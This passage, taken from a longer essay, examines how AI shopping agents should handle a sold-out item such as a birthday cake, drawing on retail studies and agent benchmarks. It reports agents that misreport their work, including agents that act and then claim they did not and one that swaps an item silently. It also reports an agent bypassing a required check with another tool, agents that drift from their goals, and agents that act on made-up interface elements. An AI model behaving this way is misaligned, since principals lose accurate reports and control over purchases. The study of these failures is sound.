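| Convenience | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Allergy | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Friendship | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

The products add up to 0.44, and 0.12 divided by 0.44 is about 0.27. Learning one fact about the principal's walk has more than halved the estimated chance that they would accept the cake. At either probability, the agent should ask if it can, but it now has a better idea of what to ask about because an allergy has become the most likely reason.

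The same fact can change which substitute looks best. Suppose the supermarket's £12 cake is labelled nut-free, so it would be acceptable in the allergy case, and half of the principals who chose Rosa's for convenience would find it good enough. At the start, the supermarket cake has a 0.55 probability of being accepted, slightly below the 0.60 for the cake across the road. Once the agent learns the fact, the probability is 0.59 for the supermarket cake and 0.27 for the one across the road.

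These results depend on the values 0.2 and 0.8, which are guesses. If Rosa's is next to the principal's bus stop, passing a nearer bakery is much less surprising. If we use 0.5 instead of 0.2, the acceptance probability falls only to 0.48.

An agent can also easily overcount repeated behaviour. A principal who has ordered from Rosa's every week for a year has chosen it over the nearer bakery 52 times, but most of those orders probably came from one habit, so the fifty-second adds very little evidence to the first. An agent that applied the same multiplication for each order would become practically certain that convenience played no part in the choice.

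Evidence of this kind helps somewhat even when the agent has not considered the real reason. Suppose the agent had never thought of allergies and split its belief between convenience and friendship in the same proportions. It would start with 0.80 on convenience and 0.20 on friendship, then move to 0.50 on each after learning about the nearer bakery. That is still too optimistic, but the agent has noticed that the principal goes out of their way for Rosa's, even if it is wrong about why.

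### Why the most similar cake may not be the best substitute

An agent that knows little about the person might look at what other customers buy. Economists use *choice models* to predict how sales will change when a product disappears. The logit model, the simplest common one, illustrates how these predictions can be wrong.

Suppose lemon cake A has 40 per cent of sales, a very similar lemon cake B has 20 per cent, and a chocolate cake has 40 per cent. In the logit model, each cake has a value *v*, and a customer chooses it with probability exp(*v*) divided by the sum of exp(*v*) over all cakes on sale. When A sells out, its term drops out of the sum and the other terms stay the same, so chocolate still outsells B by two to one. The model therefore predicts 33 per cent of sales for B and 67 per cent for chocolate.

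The model predicts that two thirds of the people who wanted one lemon cake would switch to chocolate, which is hard to believe because most of them would presumably take the other lemon cake.

The fault lies in an assumption called the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, under which the ratio between two products' sales doesn't depend on what else is available. The model makes this assumption because it treats a customer's personal liking for one cake as unrelated to their liking for any other. A shopping agent needs to know whether someone who chose A would prefer B or chocolate, but in this model the choice of A gives no information about that.

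A *nested logit* model fixes this by grouping similar products. A number λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, describes how closely liking one product in a group is linked to liking the others. At 1 there is no link, and the model becomes the simple logit. Near 0, the products in the group are almost interchangeable.

In this example, the lemon cakes together outsold chocolate by 1.5 to 1, and B made up a third of lemon sales. Under the nested model, the odds of B against chocolate are 1.5/3^λ once A is gone.

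| λ | B's share after A sells out | A's former buyers who switch to B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 66% |
| 0.25 | 53% | 83% |
| Close to 0 | 60% | Nearly all |

But somebody has to choose the groups. Suppose Rosa's sells cake A and the chocolate cake, while the bakery across the road sells B. If customers care mainly about the shop, the two cakes from Rosa's belong together, and with λ at 0.5 the model gives B 26 per cent, compared with 46 per cent when the cakes are grouped by flavour. The original sales figures fit both groupings equally well, so the agent can't use them to tell whether customers care more about the flavour or the shop. It would need to know what customers did on a day when A ran out.

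This is why similarity alone is a poor guide. A person who wants to support Rosa would rather have her chocolate cake than a rival's lemon one, even though the chocolate cake would rank near the bottom for similarity of flavour.

Even a good model of sales predicts only how buyers behave as a group. If 66 per cent of A's buyers switch to B, that may be because two thirds of them always would and a third never would. The figure is a reasonable starting estimate for a stranger, but the agent should adjust it using what it knows about the person it is acting for.

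### What shoppers give up when an item is missing

Retail researchers have asked shoppers what they do when an item is sold out. In the best-known study, Corsten and Gruen (2002) found that 31 per cent go to another shop, 26 per cent buy another brand, 19 per cent buy something else from the same brand, such as a different size, 15 per cent put off the purchase and 9 per cent don't buy at all. The Food Marketing Institute, an American trade association that co-sponsored the study, put the worldwide out-of-stock rate at 8.3 per cent in *New Industry Study Explores Root Causes of Global Out-Of-Stock Dilemma* (2002).

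Each of these reactions gives up a different part of the original plan. Going elsewhere changes the vendor, buying another brand changes the item, and waiting changes the time. No single rule suits most people. An agent that always bought the same item from another shop would do what 31 per cent of these shoppers do.

Knowing the type of product helps, though less than one might expect. Supermarket News (2002) printed the study's results for ten categories, including these five.

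| Category | Go to another shop | Buy another brand | Buy the same brand in another form | Wait | Buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetics | 43% | 8% | 12% | 22% | 15% |
| Nappies | 41% | 21% | 20% | 11% | 7% |
| Coffee | 29% | 20% | 13% | 21% | 17% |
| Salted snacks | 21% | 25% | 20% | 9% | 25% |
| Paper towels | 21% | 32% | 18% | 17% | 12% |

Many of the differences make sense given what each product is for. Few parents go without nappies, because a baby can't wait, while a quarter of the people who can't find their usual crisps don't buy any. Someone who needs a particular shade of make-up will go to another shop for it, but hardly anyone is that particular about paper towels. Still, no reaction reached 50 per cent in any of the ten categories, so an agent that knew only the category and always predicted the most common reaction would be wrong more than half the time.

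Joel Rubinson, commenting on a RetailWire article, describes the same problem from his work on shopping styles. He divided shoppers into types, such as people who plan by brand and people who look for deals, and found that the same person could belong to different types for different products. Every product category had more than one type of shopper. An agent that has learned that a person accepts substitutes for ketchup therefore can't assume the same about coffee.

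A person's loyalty to a shop can also mislead an agent. Verbeke, Farris and Thurik (1998), in *Consumer response to the preferred brand out‐of‐stock situation*, found that the way people organised their shopping trips had the strongest effect on how they responded when their preferred brand was missing. Customers loyal to one shop were more likely than others to go to another shop, the opposite of what an agent would probably infer from a year of orders. People who bought little on each trip tended to postpone the purchase instead.

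Online shoppers seem more likely to buy a substitute from the same seller. Retail Dive reports a later study by Corsten and Gruen in which 60 per cent of American shoppers who found an item out of stock online did so, compared with 45 per cent of shoppers in the worldwide 2002 study of physical shops. Half of the online substituters changed brand and half kept to the same brand. Only 15 per cent of the online shoppers went to another website, and about 10 per cent went to a physical shop. The low number who changed vendor may be surprising, since a rival website is a few clicks away.

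The later study also counted products that a website had stopped showing because of bad data. Gruen explains in the University of New Hampshire's *Major study shows just how far online inventories have to go* that a new product code, price or photograph can get lost, which makes the product disappear from the site. An agent would assume the product was unavailable and look for a substitute, although the warehouse may still have it in stock.

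These studies record what people did, or said they did, not everything they would have accepted. A shopper who drove to another shop might have been content with another brand if someone had handed it to them. A shopper who settled for another brand may only have wanted to avoid the drive, and an agent could have spared them that by ordering from the other shop. The figures therefore show that people differ over what they will give up, but not how likely someone is to accept a particular substitute.

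### An agent that knows nothing about the person

If an agent has no information about its principal, the preferences of the language model it runs on may settle the choice. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) measured such preferences by having language models choose between two hypothetical hotel options and fitting a logit model to the answers. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight on price gives the amount the language model would in effect pay for that feature.

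People value each additional floor of a hotel at about HK$22. With no information about the user, all the models valued it at much less. For another feature, Gemini 3.1 Pro's valuation was about twice the human one, and those of GPT-4o and Llama 70B were higher still. Every model also favored one of the two options regardless of what it offered. The study describes these gaps without calling them errors, which is fair, since there is no correct price for a view. But an agent booking a room for someone with ordinary tastes would weigh price against height and comfort differently than that person would.

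Models also disagree with each other. Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify’s Catalog* tested three of Anthropic's Claude models, giving them the same 20 products and only the search words to go on. In six searches, the three never agreed on what to buy. For "coffee beans", Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 favoured the dark roast with the most reviews, while Opus 5 picked a medium roast in 48 of 50 attempts and called it "the safest crowd-pleaser".

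A mild, popular product is a sensible choice for a stranger, but 48 out of 50 measures only how consistently the model picks that coffee. It doesn't mean there is a 96 per cent chance that the customer would like it. Similarly, a developer who ran the birthday errand 50 times and saw the agent buy the £34 cake every time would learn nothing about whether the principal would accept that cake.

The wording of the task can make this worse. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) describes shopping experiments in which the agent was told to add "the best product from the open tabs" to the basket. A person given that instruction would want to know who the product was for. Likewise, when Rosa's is closed, the agent should look for the best cake for this principal on this occasion. If it searches only for "the best lemon cake nearby", it ignores most of the information it could have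 used.

### How often people accept a grocery substitute

Grocers have the most experience with this problem. Venkatesan (2021), writing as an executive vice president at Walmart Global Tech, claimed in *How Walmart is Using A.I. To Make Smarter Substitutions in Online Grocery* that customers accepted more than 95 per cent of substitutes after the company introduced a new system. In his example, a customer orders cherry yogurt when only strawberry, raspberry and blueberry are left. The system chooses a substitute based on the size, brand and price of the alternatives, what other shoppers buy and what this customer has liked before. It learns from each acceptance and refusal.

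The figure supports letting agents substitute, since it suggests that software with a long record of someone's shopping can guess very well which yogurt they would accept. If customers say yes 19 times out of 20, most of the time there was no need to ask them.

But Walmart did ask those questions. Its system proposed a substitute, and the customer could approve it or turn it down. The 95 per cent therefore describes proposals, not purchases Walmart made without asking. Venkatesan doesn't give the earlier rate or explain how the company counted customers who never answered. The second omission could matter a great deal. RetailWire quotes Walmart's website as telling customers in 2022 that they had a limited time to respond to an email about a substitute, and some will have missed the deadline.

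Customers reported much worse results a year before Walmart's announcement. RetailWire reports that in a Retail Feedback Group survey from April and May 2020, 49 per cent of online grocery buyers had encountered missing items. Of those, 17 per cent found acceptable substitutes for all the missing items, half for some, and a third for none.

Part of the gap arises because Walmart counted substitutes while the survey counted customers, and a customer missing several items needs a good substitute for each to be fully satisfied. But that doesn't explain all of it. If every customer had been missing exactly two items, and each item had a 41 per cent chance of an acceptable substitute, 17 per cent would have found substitutes for both, 48 per cent for one and 35 per cent for neither, which is almost exactly what the survey found. Real customers were missing different numbers of items, so 41 per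 cent is only a rough indication, but it is far below Walmart's 95 per cent.

The timing explains more. Many shelves were bare in the spring of 2020, and knowing a customer's tastes doesn't help when there is no flour to offer. If a system proposes nothing when the shelf is empty, the customer has nothing to refuse, so bare shelves don't necessarily lower its acceptance rate.

People may also accept substitutes they don't much like. Otherwise, it would be hard to explain why acceptance is nearly universal when Hoang and Breugelmans report widespread dissatisfaction. Someone who needs yogurt for breakfast will accept the strawberry and still be dissatisfied with it.

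A refusal is informative only if the system knows the reason. Oliver Guy, another commenter on RetailWire, suggests asking customers why a substitute was unsuitable, for example because they were following a recipe. A customer might reject strawberry yogurt because they dislike strawberries, which is relevant to every strawberry product, or because they were making a cherry cheesecake, in which case a jar of cherries would have been a better substitute.

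None of this transfers easily to the birthday errand. Walmart's system has millions of orders to learn from and mostly deals with cheap things that people buy repeatedly, while an agent may order only one birthday cake a year for its principal.

### Why the best-looking substitute tends to disappoint

Even an agent whose guesses are right on average will overestimate the chance that the person will accept the substitute it picks. Suppose five bakeries have lemon cakes, and the person would accept any one of them with probability 0.70. The agent's estimate for each cake is equally likely to be 0.80 or 0.60.

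The agent picks the cake with the highest estimate. All five estimates come out low only 1 time in 32, so the other 31 times the agent chooses a cake it rates at 0.80. Principals will accept only 70 per cent of these. With a single bakery, the agent would have overrated the cake only half the time. Searching more shops has made the agent's confidence less reliable, although the cake is no worse.

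Decision analysts call this the *optimiser's curse*. The option with the highest estimate is usually good, overestimated, or both, and the agent can't tell how much of the estimate is error.

The agent can correct for this by pulling each estimate towards the average. Suppose people accept 70 per cent of substitutes overall, the true rates for different cakes typically vary by about 5 points around that, and the agent's errors are typically about 10 points. If both follow a bell curve, the agent should keep only a fifth of the distance between its estimate and the average, because 5² ÷ (5² + 10²) is 0.2. A cake that it rates at 0.90 should then count as 0.74. In the earlier example of a refundable cake, the agent would buy at once at 0.90 but send a text at 0.74.

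A developer checking the agent's estimates against its record of acceptances should look only at the substitutes the agent chose. Testing the estimates on cakes picked at random would miss the problem, because the errors that matter are the ones that put a cake at the top of the list.

Some of these errors are systematic. If one bakery's page lists ground almonds and another's doesn't list ingredients, the agent will rate the first cake lower and has no reason to do the same for the second. It may then choose the cake it knows least about. A careful agent would lower its estimate for a cake with no listed ingredients, or ring the bakery to ask.

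### What agents leave unread

Recent experiments suggest that agents don't always check product information. According to Market Business News, Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested eight language models in a simulated shop called Tool-Lab, where a model had to request each piece of information about a product separately. Their working paper, revised in October 2026, has not been peer-reviewed.

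In one experiment, the models chose between coffees. Some models had a clear goal, to find the lowest price by weight, and others had a vaguer one. A model needed both the price and the weight to answer correctly, since a 250-gram bag at $8 costs more per gram than a one-kilogram bag at $20. The researchers also varied whether each request for information carried a simulated $10 charge.

| | Information free | $10 for each request |
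|---|---|---|
| Specific goal | 94% | 83% |
| Vague goal | 89% | 29% |

The percentages show how often the models chose the coffee with the lowest unit price. Either handicap alone lowered that rate modestly. Both together lowered it sharply, because the models often stopped requesting the weight of the bag, and sometimes the cents in the price. Showing dollars and cents separately is unusual, so Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with the two shown together, though models could still fail to request the weight.

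A fair objection is that a model facing a $10 charge is right to save money on a bag of coffee, and a low unit price may not be the only sensible reading of a vague goal. The charge is also artificial, since real agents don't pay shops to read a label. But they do have limited time and computing, and an instruction like "get a lemon cake" leaves many details unstated. The result suggests that an agent under pressure will skip those details, which in the birthday errand include the ingredients.

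*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared five models with data on human shoppers over 7,000 sessions and found that the agents searched more extensively than people do, but were least likely to inspect products in the middle of a list. They neglected these products less when set to reason for longer. An agent set to reason only briefly might therefore miss a suitable cake in tenth place out of twenty and truthfully report that it had found nothing better.

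An agent can fail a whole task because it lacks one crucial fact. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) removed one of the look-up tools that agents needed for a set of retail tasks but left them every tool for taking action. The success rate fell from 67 to 24 per cent. The agents also made fewer requests on average, 5.0 against 6.6, which made them cheaper to run. In a repeat of the test, agents completed 14 of 67 tasks without the tool and 44 with every tool. In the other conditions, the number of requests didn't reliably separate success from failure, which depended on whether the agent had enough of the right information. Similarly, a shopping agent that reads thirty reviews but no ingredients list may lack the fact it needs to choose a substitute.

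Finding the right information can raise the acceptance probability considerably. In the Bayesian example, the cake across the road had a 0.27 chance of being acceptable once the agent knew about the nearer bakery. If the agent rings the shop and learns that its kitchen is free of nuts, the cake becomes acceptable in the allergy case too, and the probability rises to 0.73. The remaining 0.27 is the chance that Rosa is a friend. The agent can't learn that from a label, and unless the principal's messages include it, it falls into iPrefBench's category of details that only the person can supply.

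## Does substitution lead the agent away from its goal?

An agent that guesses wrong about which cake the principal would like has made an ordinary mistake. Goal drift would be worse, because the agent would no longer be trying to get what the principal wanted.

A substitute serves the principal's goal if the agent chooses it to provide what the principal wanted from the named shop or item, and would drop it on learning that it doesn't. If the agent instead treats getting the substitute, or just finishing the errand, as success in itself, the substitute has replaced the goal.

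Suppose the agent has put the £34 cake on hold, and Rosa rings to say she has opened after all and has a lemon cake. An agent that still has the original goal releases the hold and orders from Rosa's. One that has drifted buys the £34 cake anyway, because buying that cake has become its task. The two agents behave identically until Rosa rings, so a single purchase is weak evidence about drift. By the same test, an agent that buys a cake containing almonds because it doesn't know about the allergy hasn't drifted if it would have chosen differently had it known.

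Substitution could lead the agent away from its goal in at least three ways. Small changes can add up, the agent can redescribe the goal more broadly, and its training may have favoured finishing the task over reporting failure.

### Small changes that add up

Suppose the bakery across the road sells its last lemon cake while the agent is reading the menu. The agent tries the supermarket, which has also sold out but expects more on Sunday. Sunday's delivery contains no cakes, so the agent chooses flowers instead.

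| Candidate | Original conditions it still meets | Chance that every change so far is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| £34 lemon cake from across the road, Saturday | Lemon cake, about £30, by 3 pm on Saturday | 0.90 |
| £12 lemon cake from the supermarket, Saturday | Lemon cake, by 3 pm on Saturday | 0.81 |
| £12 lemon cake from the supermarket, Sunday | Lemon cake | 0.73 |
| Flowers from the supermarket, Sunday | None | 0.66 |

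The last column assumes that each change has a 0.9 chance of being acceptable, independently of the others, so the chance that four changes are all acceptable is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Without independence, the chance could be higher, but it could also be lower. If one principal in ten objects to each change, it is 0.90 when the same people object every time and 0.60 when different people do.

But even 0.60 is far too high for Sunday flowers in place of a cake for Saturday's party. The 0.9s look plausible only because the agent compares each candidate with the one before it. A supermarket cake on Sunday is very similar to the same cake on Saturday, but it comes too late for the party. Each candidate drops one more of the original conditions, and the last one meets none of them.

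Comparing each candidate with the one before it also makes the agent miss better options. Once the agent is willing to consider Sunday, Rosa's is available again, and a cake from there would meet three of the four original conditions. But an agent looking for something like the supermarket cake has no reason to check Rosa's again.

The same error can make a sensible rule about when to ask fail. In the earlier example of a refundable cake, the agent should buy without asking only if the chance of approval is above 0.80. If it checks each change separately, it makes all four without asking, because each has a 0.90 chance of approval. If it checked the combined chance instead, it would stop to ask at the third change, where that chance falls to 0.73.

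### A broader description of the goal

An agent can also go from cake to flowers in one step if it decides that the goal was "a nice birthday". This is hard to catch because the principal did want a nice birthday, and flowers would contribute to one, as would a magician or a gift voucher.

Broader purposes are useful for ruling out options. An agent that knows the cake is for a party can reject Sunday, and one that knows the guests should enjoy themselves has a reason to check for nuts. Broader purposes can also justify dropping a condition that has become impossible to meet, such as "from Rosa's", but not dropping "cake" while another shop still has one.

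This limit leaves some hard cases. If no shop has a cake of any kind, the agent has to stop or pursue a more general goal, such as bringing something to the party, and it can't tell from the instruction whether the principal would prefer pastries, flowers or nothing. Continuing would mean choosing what the party should have, so it seems better to report back at that point.

### Training that rewards finishing

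Developers can train agents by having them attempt tasks and reinforcing the attempts that an automatic checker scores well. If the checker gives one point for a completed order and none for a report that the item is unavailable, a substitute with even a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing the check scores higher, on average, than an honest report. Training only on tasks that can be completed could have a similar effect, because stopping is always the wrong answer on those tasks.

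That explanation based on incentives is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how language models respond to several problems, including tasks that can't be done. They ran agents on websites and office software until the screen made the problem clear, for instance when the page lacked a field the user wanted filled in. They froze the situation there and asked each model for its next action. Another model graded whether each answer recognised the problem, invented something, such as a button that wasn't on the page, or did neither and kept looking.

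On the impossible tasks, the models acted on something they had made up between 35 and 65 per cent of the time, with GPT-4o at 59 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 46 per cent. Judging by the average scores, GPT-4o clearly recognised the problem only about 8 per cent of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 13 per cent. These figures are rough and the models are now old. The grader also agreed with human graders on only about three quarters of a sample.

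An agent that behaved like this in the birthday errand would try to press an "order for Saturday" button that Rosa's website doesn't have. In a sense, it would be sticking too closely to the original order rather than substituting anything. The result fits the idea that training makes models less likely to report failure, but Zhang and colleagues suggest another cause. They think training on open-ended conversation probably encourages models to fill gaps with plausible guesses.

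In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 newer models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. The agent should act in one task of each pair. In the other, a single change to the request, the tools or the data makes acting wrong, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. A pair counts as right only if the agent handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore gets no pairs right, and one that chooses at random can expect to get at most a quarter.

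On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6 per cent of the tasks that called for action and held back correctly in 59.1 per cent of the others. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5 per cent of pairs. When the problem came up only during the task, in 74 per cent of failures the agent had already seen the warning and carried on. For example, a shopping agent might read that a shop is closed until Sunday and still place the order.

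Some of these agents did something closer to substitution. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions, seven models cancelled before pointing out the contradiction, which left the user with no flight. Claude Opus 4.7 used an alternative tool to get around a check that one task required. It replaced a step that the instructions had fixed, and a principal would want to know about that kind of change.

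Still, none of the eight obstacles in the test is a sold-out item. The closest are probably missing and broken tools. The models got 61 per cent of those pairs right, compared with 40 per cent when information was missing, ambiguous or conflicting, and 33 per cent when the user's conditions contradicted one another. Agents may therefore be better at recognising a closed shop than the overall score suggests. Liu and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Luo and colleagues that is much closer to the birthday errand. It adapts a simulated online shop so that the target item is missing, then measures whether and how quickly agents stop.

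If training rewarded agents for completing tasks, we would expect the gap between acting and holding back. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that evaluating agents only on whether they complete tasks biases them towards compliance.

But the differences between models suggest that this bias is avoidable. Claude Opus 4.7 held back correctly more often (79.0 per cent) than it acted correctly (76.5 per cent). Over successive generations, the Claude and Gemini models improved at holding back by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at holding back. Developers can evidently train agents to hold back, but Liu and colleagues compared finished models without varying the training, so their results don't show which training choices made the difference.

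### Visa's shopping test

In November 2026 Visa published results from a test closer to ordinary shopping. It gave 22 models from 12 developers 15 shopping tasks, such as choosing a television or a laptop, with three attempts at each. The customer left out important details. In the television task, for example, the customer mentioned a brand a relative had recommended but not their budget or the video formats they needed. To pass, a model had to uncover all the requirements through conversation and then buy a suitable product, or buy nothing if there wasn't one.

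The models failed 42.8 per cent of attempts, and 54 per cent of those failures, or about 23 per cent of all attempts, still ended in a purchase. Realtid's *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare*, a Swedish press report, describes these purchases as products that didn't meet the user's requirements. Visa's category also includes purchases where the model didn't find out everything the customer needed, and some of those products may have been suitable by luck.

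The test therefore measures mismatched and poorly justified purchases, not what a model does when a named item sells out. An agent that buys the wrong television hasn't necessarily drifted from its goal, since it may have misunderstood the customer. But the result suggests that many agents would start looking for a substitute without fully understanding what the original was for. The five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent for the five that uncovered the fewest.

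### Experiments on drift in general

Researchers have tested goal drift directly, though not with closed shops. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated share portfolio with a goal such as maximising profits or minimising carbon emissions. The agents then received news articles and emails that contained pressure to pursue the opposite goal, but no order to change.

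The main drift score is the share of the budget an agent put into suitable investments without pressure, minus the share it put into them under pressure. If the share fell from 80 to 60 per cent, the score would be 0.2. With a plain statement of the goal, the four models tested scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was to pursue profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was to cut emissions.

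Another of these experiments resembles Rosa's reopening. The agent had to pursue a temporary goal, such as making profits until the fund reached a certain size, and then return to its original goal of cutting emissions. All the agents drifted more when the temporary phase lasted longer. Arike and colleagues counted it as drift if an agent failed to sell the shares it had bought for the temporary goal, which is similar to leaving the £34 cake on order after Rosa's has reopened.

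Newer models do better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with eight models or model versions. All except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the profit goal for 30 rounds, apart from minor fluctuations. But when newer models took over a portfolio from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. In one version of the test, the models put new money into the right shares but kept the wrong ones they had inherited, so they had apparently recognised the goal without fully returning to it.

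These results concern drift in general. Suitable shares were always on sale, so the agents never had to find a substitute. The pressure also came from people arguing for a rival goal, which doesn't happen when a bakery is simply closed. A birthday errand is short, too, and current models seem unlikely to drift from the goal of buying a cake in that time.

The experiments are more relevant to long errands and to agents that hand work to one another. Suppose a cheap agent spends the morning searching and passes on a record that ends with a supermarket cake on Sunday. A more capable agent might then take over and treat that cake as the order, even though the principal's original instruction is still at the top of the record. Menon and colleagues didn't test shopping, and their preliminary results from a simulated emergency room suggest that the effect of inheriting another agent's record depends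 heavily on the setting.

### Why one substitute usually isn't drift

Defenders of substitution can fairly object that these arguments would treat every change of plan as goal drift. An agent that finds Rosa's closed, buys a refundable lemon cake across the road and tells the principal at once has changed the means of getting a cake. The cake still arrives by three. The principal can cancel it, and so can the agent if Rosa then rings.

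Substituting can even be a sign that the agent has kept the goal in mind. An agent that keeps trying to press an order button that doesn't exist is putting the shop ahead of the party the order is for, and so is one that refuses every substitute while the principal can't be reached.

The objection holds for a single change that the agent discloses and the principal can reverse. It doesn't cover the changes that follow, and an agent can drift from its goal even while disclosing everything it does.

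Someone who cares mainly about corrigibility may still prefer that the agent report back rather than buy the £34 cake. They can hold that preference because of their view about who should decide, without claiming that buying one substitute cake would lead an agent to eventually buy flowers instead.

### Keeping the original instruction in view

The easiest way to guard against accumulated changes is to compare every candidate with the original instruction instead of the last substitute. In the birthday errand, the supermarket flowers would immediately fail all four conditions.

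The closest experimental support comes from Arike and colleagues, who found that drift fell significantly in every model when they told agents that their stated goal was the only one and that they should ignore the competing goal. Menon and colleagues found a smaller and less consistent benefit from clearer instructions, which helped GPT-5-mini most. Neither study shows that rereading a shopping order prevents bad substitutions, and an agent can recognise its goal and still fail to act on it. But rereading the order takes almost no effort. When one agent takes over from another, the developer could also put the original order and a list of the changes before the full history, so that the new agent doesn't mistake the latest substitute for the order.

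A cap on the number of changes is easy to enforce but crude. A limit of one would allow a change from cake to flowers but forbid buying a different brand of candles from a different shop, even though hardly anyone would mind that substitution. The cap works better if the agent can make one small change but must ask before making a second. The agent should count changes from the original order. Otherwise it can replace the vendor, restart the count and then replace the item without asking.

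Keeping stated requirements fixed protects more of what the principal cares about, but "from Rosa's" is also a stated requirement, so an agent that can't relax any of them can't substitute at all. A workable compromise is to relax only what the obstacle makes impossible to keep. Rosa's closure forces a change of shop or day, and the party rules out changing the day, so the agent may look at other shops but must keep the flavour, the deadline and the approximate price. This rule also stops the agent from broadening the goal to "a nice birthday" and dropping the cake, because Rosa's closure doesn't make cake unavailable. It doesn't protect a requirement that the principal never stated, such as the allergy.

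Payment systems can enforce some requirements from outside the agent, as AP2 does. The Los Angeles Times article *Visa lets ChatGPT spend your money, promising new guardrails for AI shopping* (2026) reports that Visa promised spending limits, approved merchants and required approval steps for purchases through ChatGPT. Flowers from an approved supermarket would pass the limits on price and merchant, so only the approval step could catch the substitution.

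Permission for one substitute shouldn't automatically extend to the next. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) describes a study in which people act as buyers and choose how far an agent may go on its own: not buy, ask for confirmation, or buy automatically. A principal using that scale might allow an automatic purchase from another bakery but want to confirm anything from a supermarket, even if they would usually say yes.

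The agent should disclose each change by comparing the new option with the original order. "The supermarket's cake is available on Sunday instead" is true but mentions only the latest change. "You asked for a £30 cake from Rosa's by three today, and the best I can find is a £12 supermarket cake tomorrow" shows the principal how much of the original order has been lost. The agent should send this comparison before it buys anything it can't return.

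Principals also need a record that doesn't depend on the agent's own account. Liu and colleagues found that in 2.6 per cent of attempts at tasks where agents should have held back, the agent acted and then claimed it hadn't. For tasks that involved changing something, such as sending money, the rate was about 10 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 9 per cent for GPT-5.2. A receipt sent directly by the shop or bank would expose such a false claim.

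None of these checks removes an incentive that training has already built in. To remove it, developers would have to give credit for accurate reports of failure. If any report of failure earned half as much credit as success, an agent would do best to give up on every task it had less than an even chance of completing. Developers can avoid this by crediting such reports only when the target really is unavailable, and by pairing each impossible errand with a nearly identical possible one, as Liu and colleagues did in their test. They would also need errands in which the principal has allowed a substitute and the agent loses points for failing to buy it. Otherwise, the agent might learn to report back whenever an item is missing.

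## What do questions and wrong substitutes cost?

The earlier examples used invented costs of £1 for a question and £5 or £40 for a wrong substitute. Tests published in 2026 give a better idea of how often agents ask and how much the answers help. Who pays for a wrong purchase depends largely on the terms that shops and payment companies set.

### A phone agent with somebody to ask

Researchers at Ohio State University and Apple published iPrefBench in October 2026. It gives an agent 130 requests on a simulated iPhone with 26 imitation apps for things like groceries, restaurant tables and flights. The phone belongs to an invented person, Jordan Avery, and the agent starts with a log of 3,051 events from Jordan's past. A language model plays Jordan and answers the agent's questions, but is instructed not to volunteer anything.

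In an example from Ning and colleagues, Jordan says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The restaurant is in the log, but only Jordan knows the time and the number of guests. Where possible, the right answer differs from the app's default, so an agent that accepts the defaults will rarely succeed by luck.

A task counts as a success only if the agent performs every required operation and gets every personal choice right. Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding on 47.7 per cent of the tasks, while the other six models succeeded on 26.2 to 39.2 per cent. Claude Opus 5 performed 91.6 per cent of the operations but got only 69.4 per cent of the choices right.

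The main reason is that the agents rarely asked. Opus 5 asked for 44.2 per cent of the details that only Jordan could supply, a measure called *recall*, and Gemini 3.7 Flash asked for 10.6 per cent. The agents also wasted some of their questions. *Precision*, the share of their requests for information that obtained a new detail they needed, ranged from 60 to 77 per cent.

The agents had trouble deciding to ask, but when they did, their questions were nearly always clear. Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking in its written reasoning, then reasoned its way to a guess instead.

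Knowing more about Jordan didn't fix this. When Qwen3.8-27B received the 50 most relevant events from the log instead of none, its score on details it could infer rose from 35 to 63 per cent. But its recall fell from 33.6 to 21.2 per cent as it received more of the log. An agent with a year of orders from Rosa's might likewise be less likely to ask about the one guest who doesn't appear in them.

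### Three ways to handle a missing item badly

In 13 of the tasks, Jordan's preferred option is unavailable. The agent should notice this and tell Jordan, then either buy a substitute that Jordan accepts or stop. Agents asked 2.3 times as many questions in these tasks as they did overall, and every agent did better on the details that only Jordan could supply. Agents seem more likely to ask when an item is visibly out of stock than when a preference is unstated.

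But the starting rate was low. If each model's questions rose by that factor, Opus 5 would ask about 0.8 questions per task and Gemini 3.7 Flash about 0.2. These results are also rough, because with only 13 tasks, one task changes an agent's success rate by nearly 8 percentage points.

Ning and colleagues describe three ways agents failed these tasks. In one case, Jordan wants the ribeye steak from a previous Costco order, and Costco has none. The agent tries ten different searches, looks through the meat section twice and reaches the limit of 50 steps with an empty basket. Jordan would have accepted a New York strip steak, from another shop if necessary. The agent's instructions may be part of the reason it failed, because they required it to keep trying other approaches and not stop early. They also required it to ask about details that mattered and that it couldn't settle.

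In another case, Jordan asks the agent to replace an insulated tumbler, which was cream according to the log. The agent suspects that cream is out of stock and silently substitutes another colour, Rose Quartz. It tells Jordan that it has reordered the tumbler but doesn't mention the colour. Jordan would have been happy with black, so a question would have led to an acceptable purchase.

The last agent is putting together Jordan's weekly order from Trader Joe's and can't find the orange chicken that Jordan always buys. It considers searching for other chicken but moves on to the gnocchi and places the order with no chicken. Jordan would have accepted grilled chicken strips. Skipping the item wastes no money, but Jordan may not notice that the chicken is missing until dinner.

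These are single cases chosen to illustrate the failures. Ning and colleagues don't report how often each one occurred, so we can't tell from the test how common silent substitution is.

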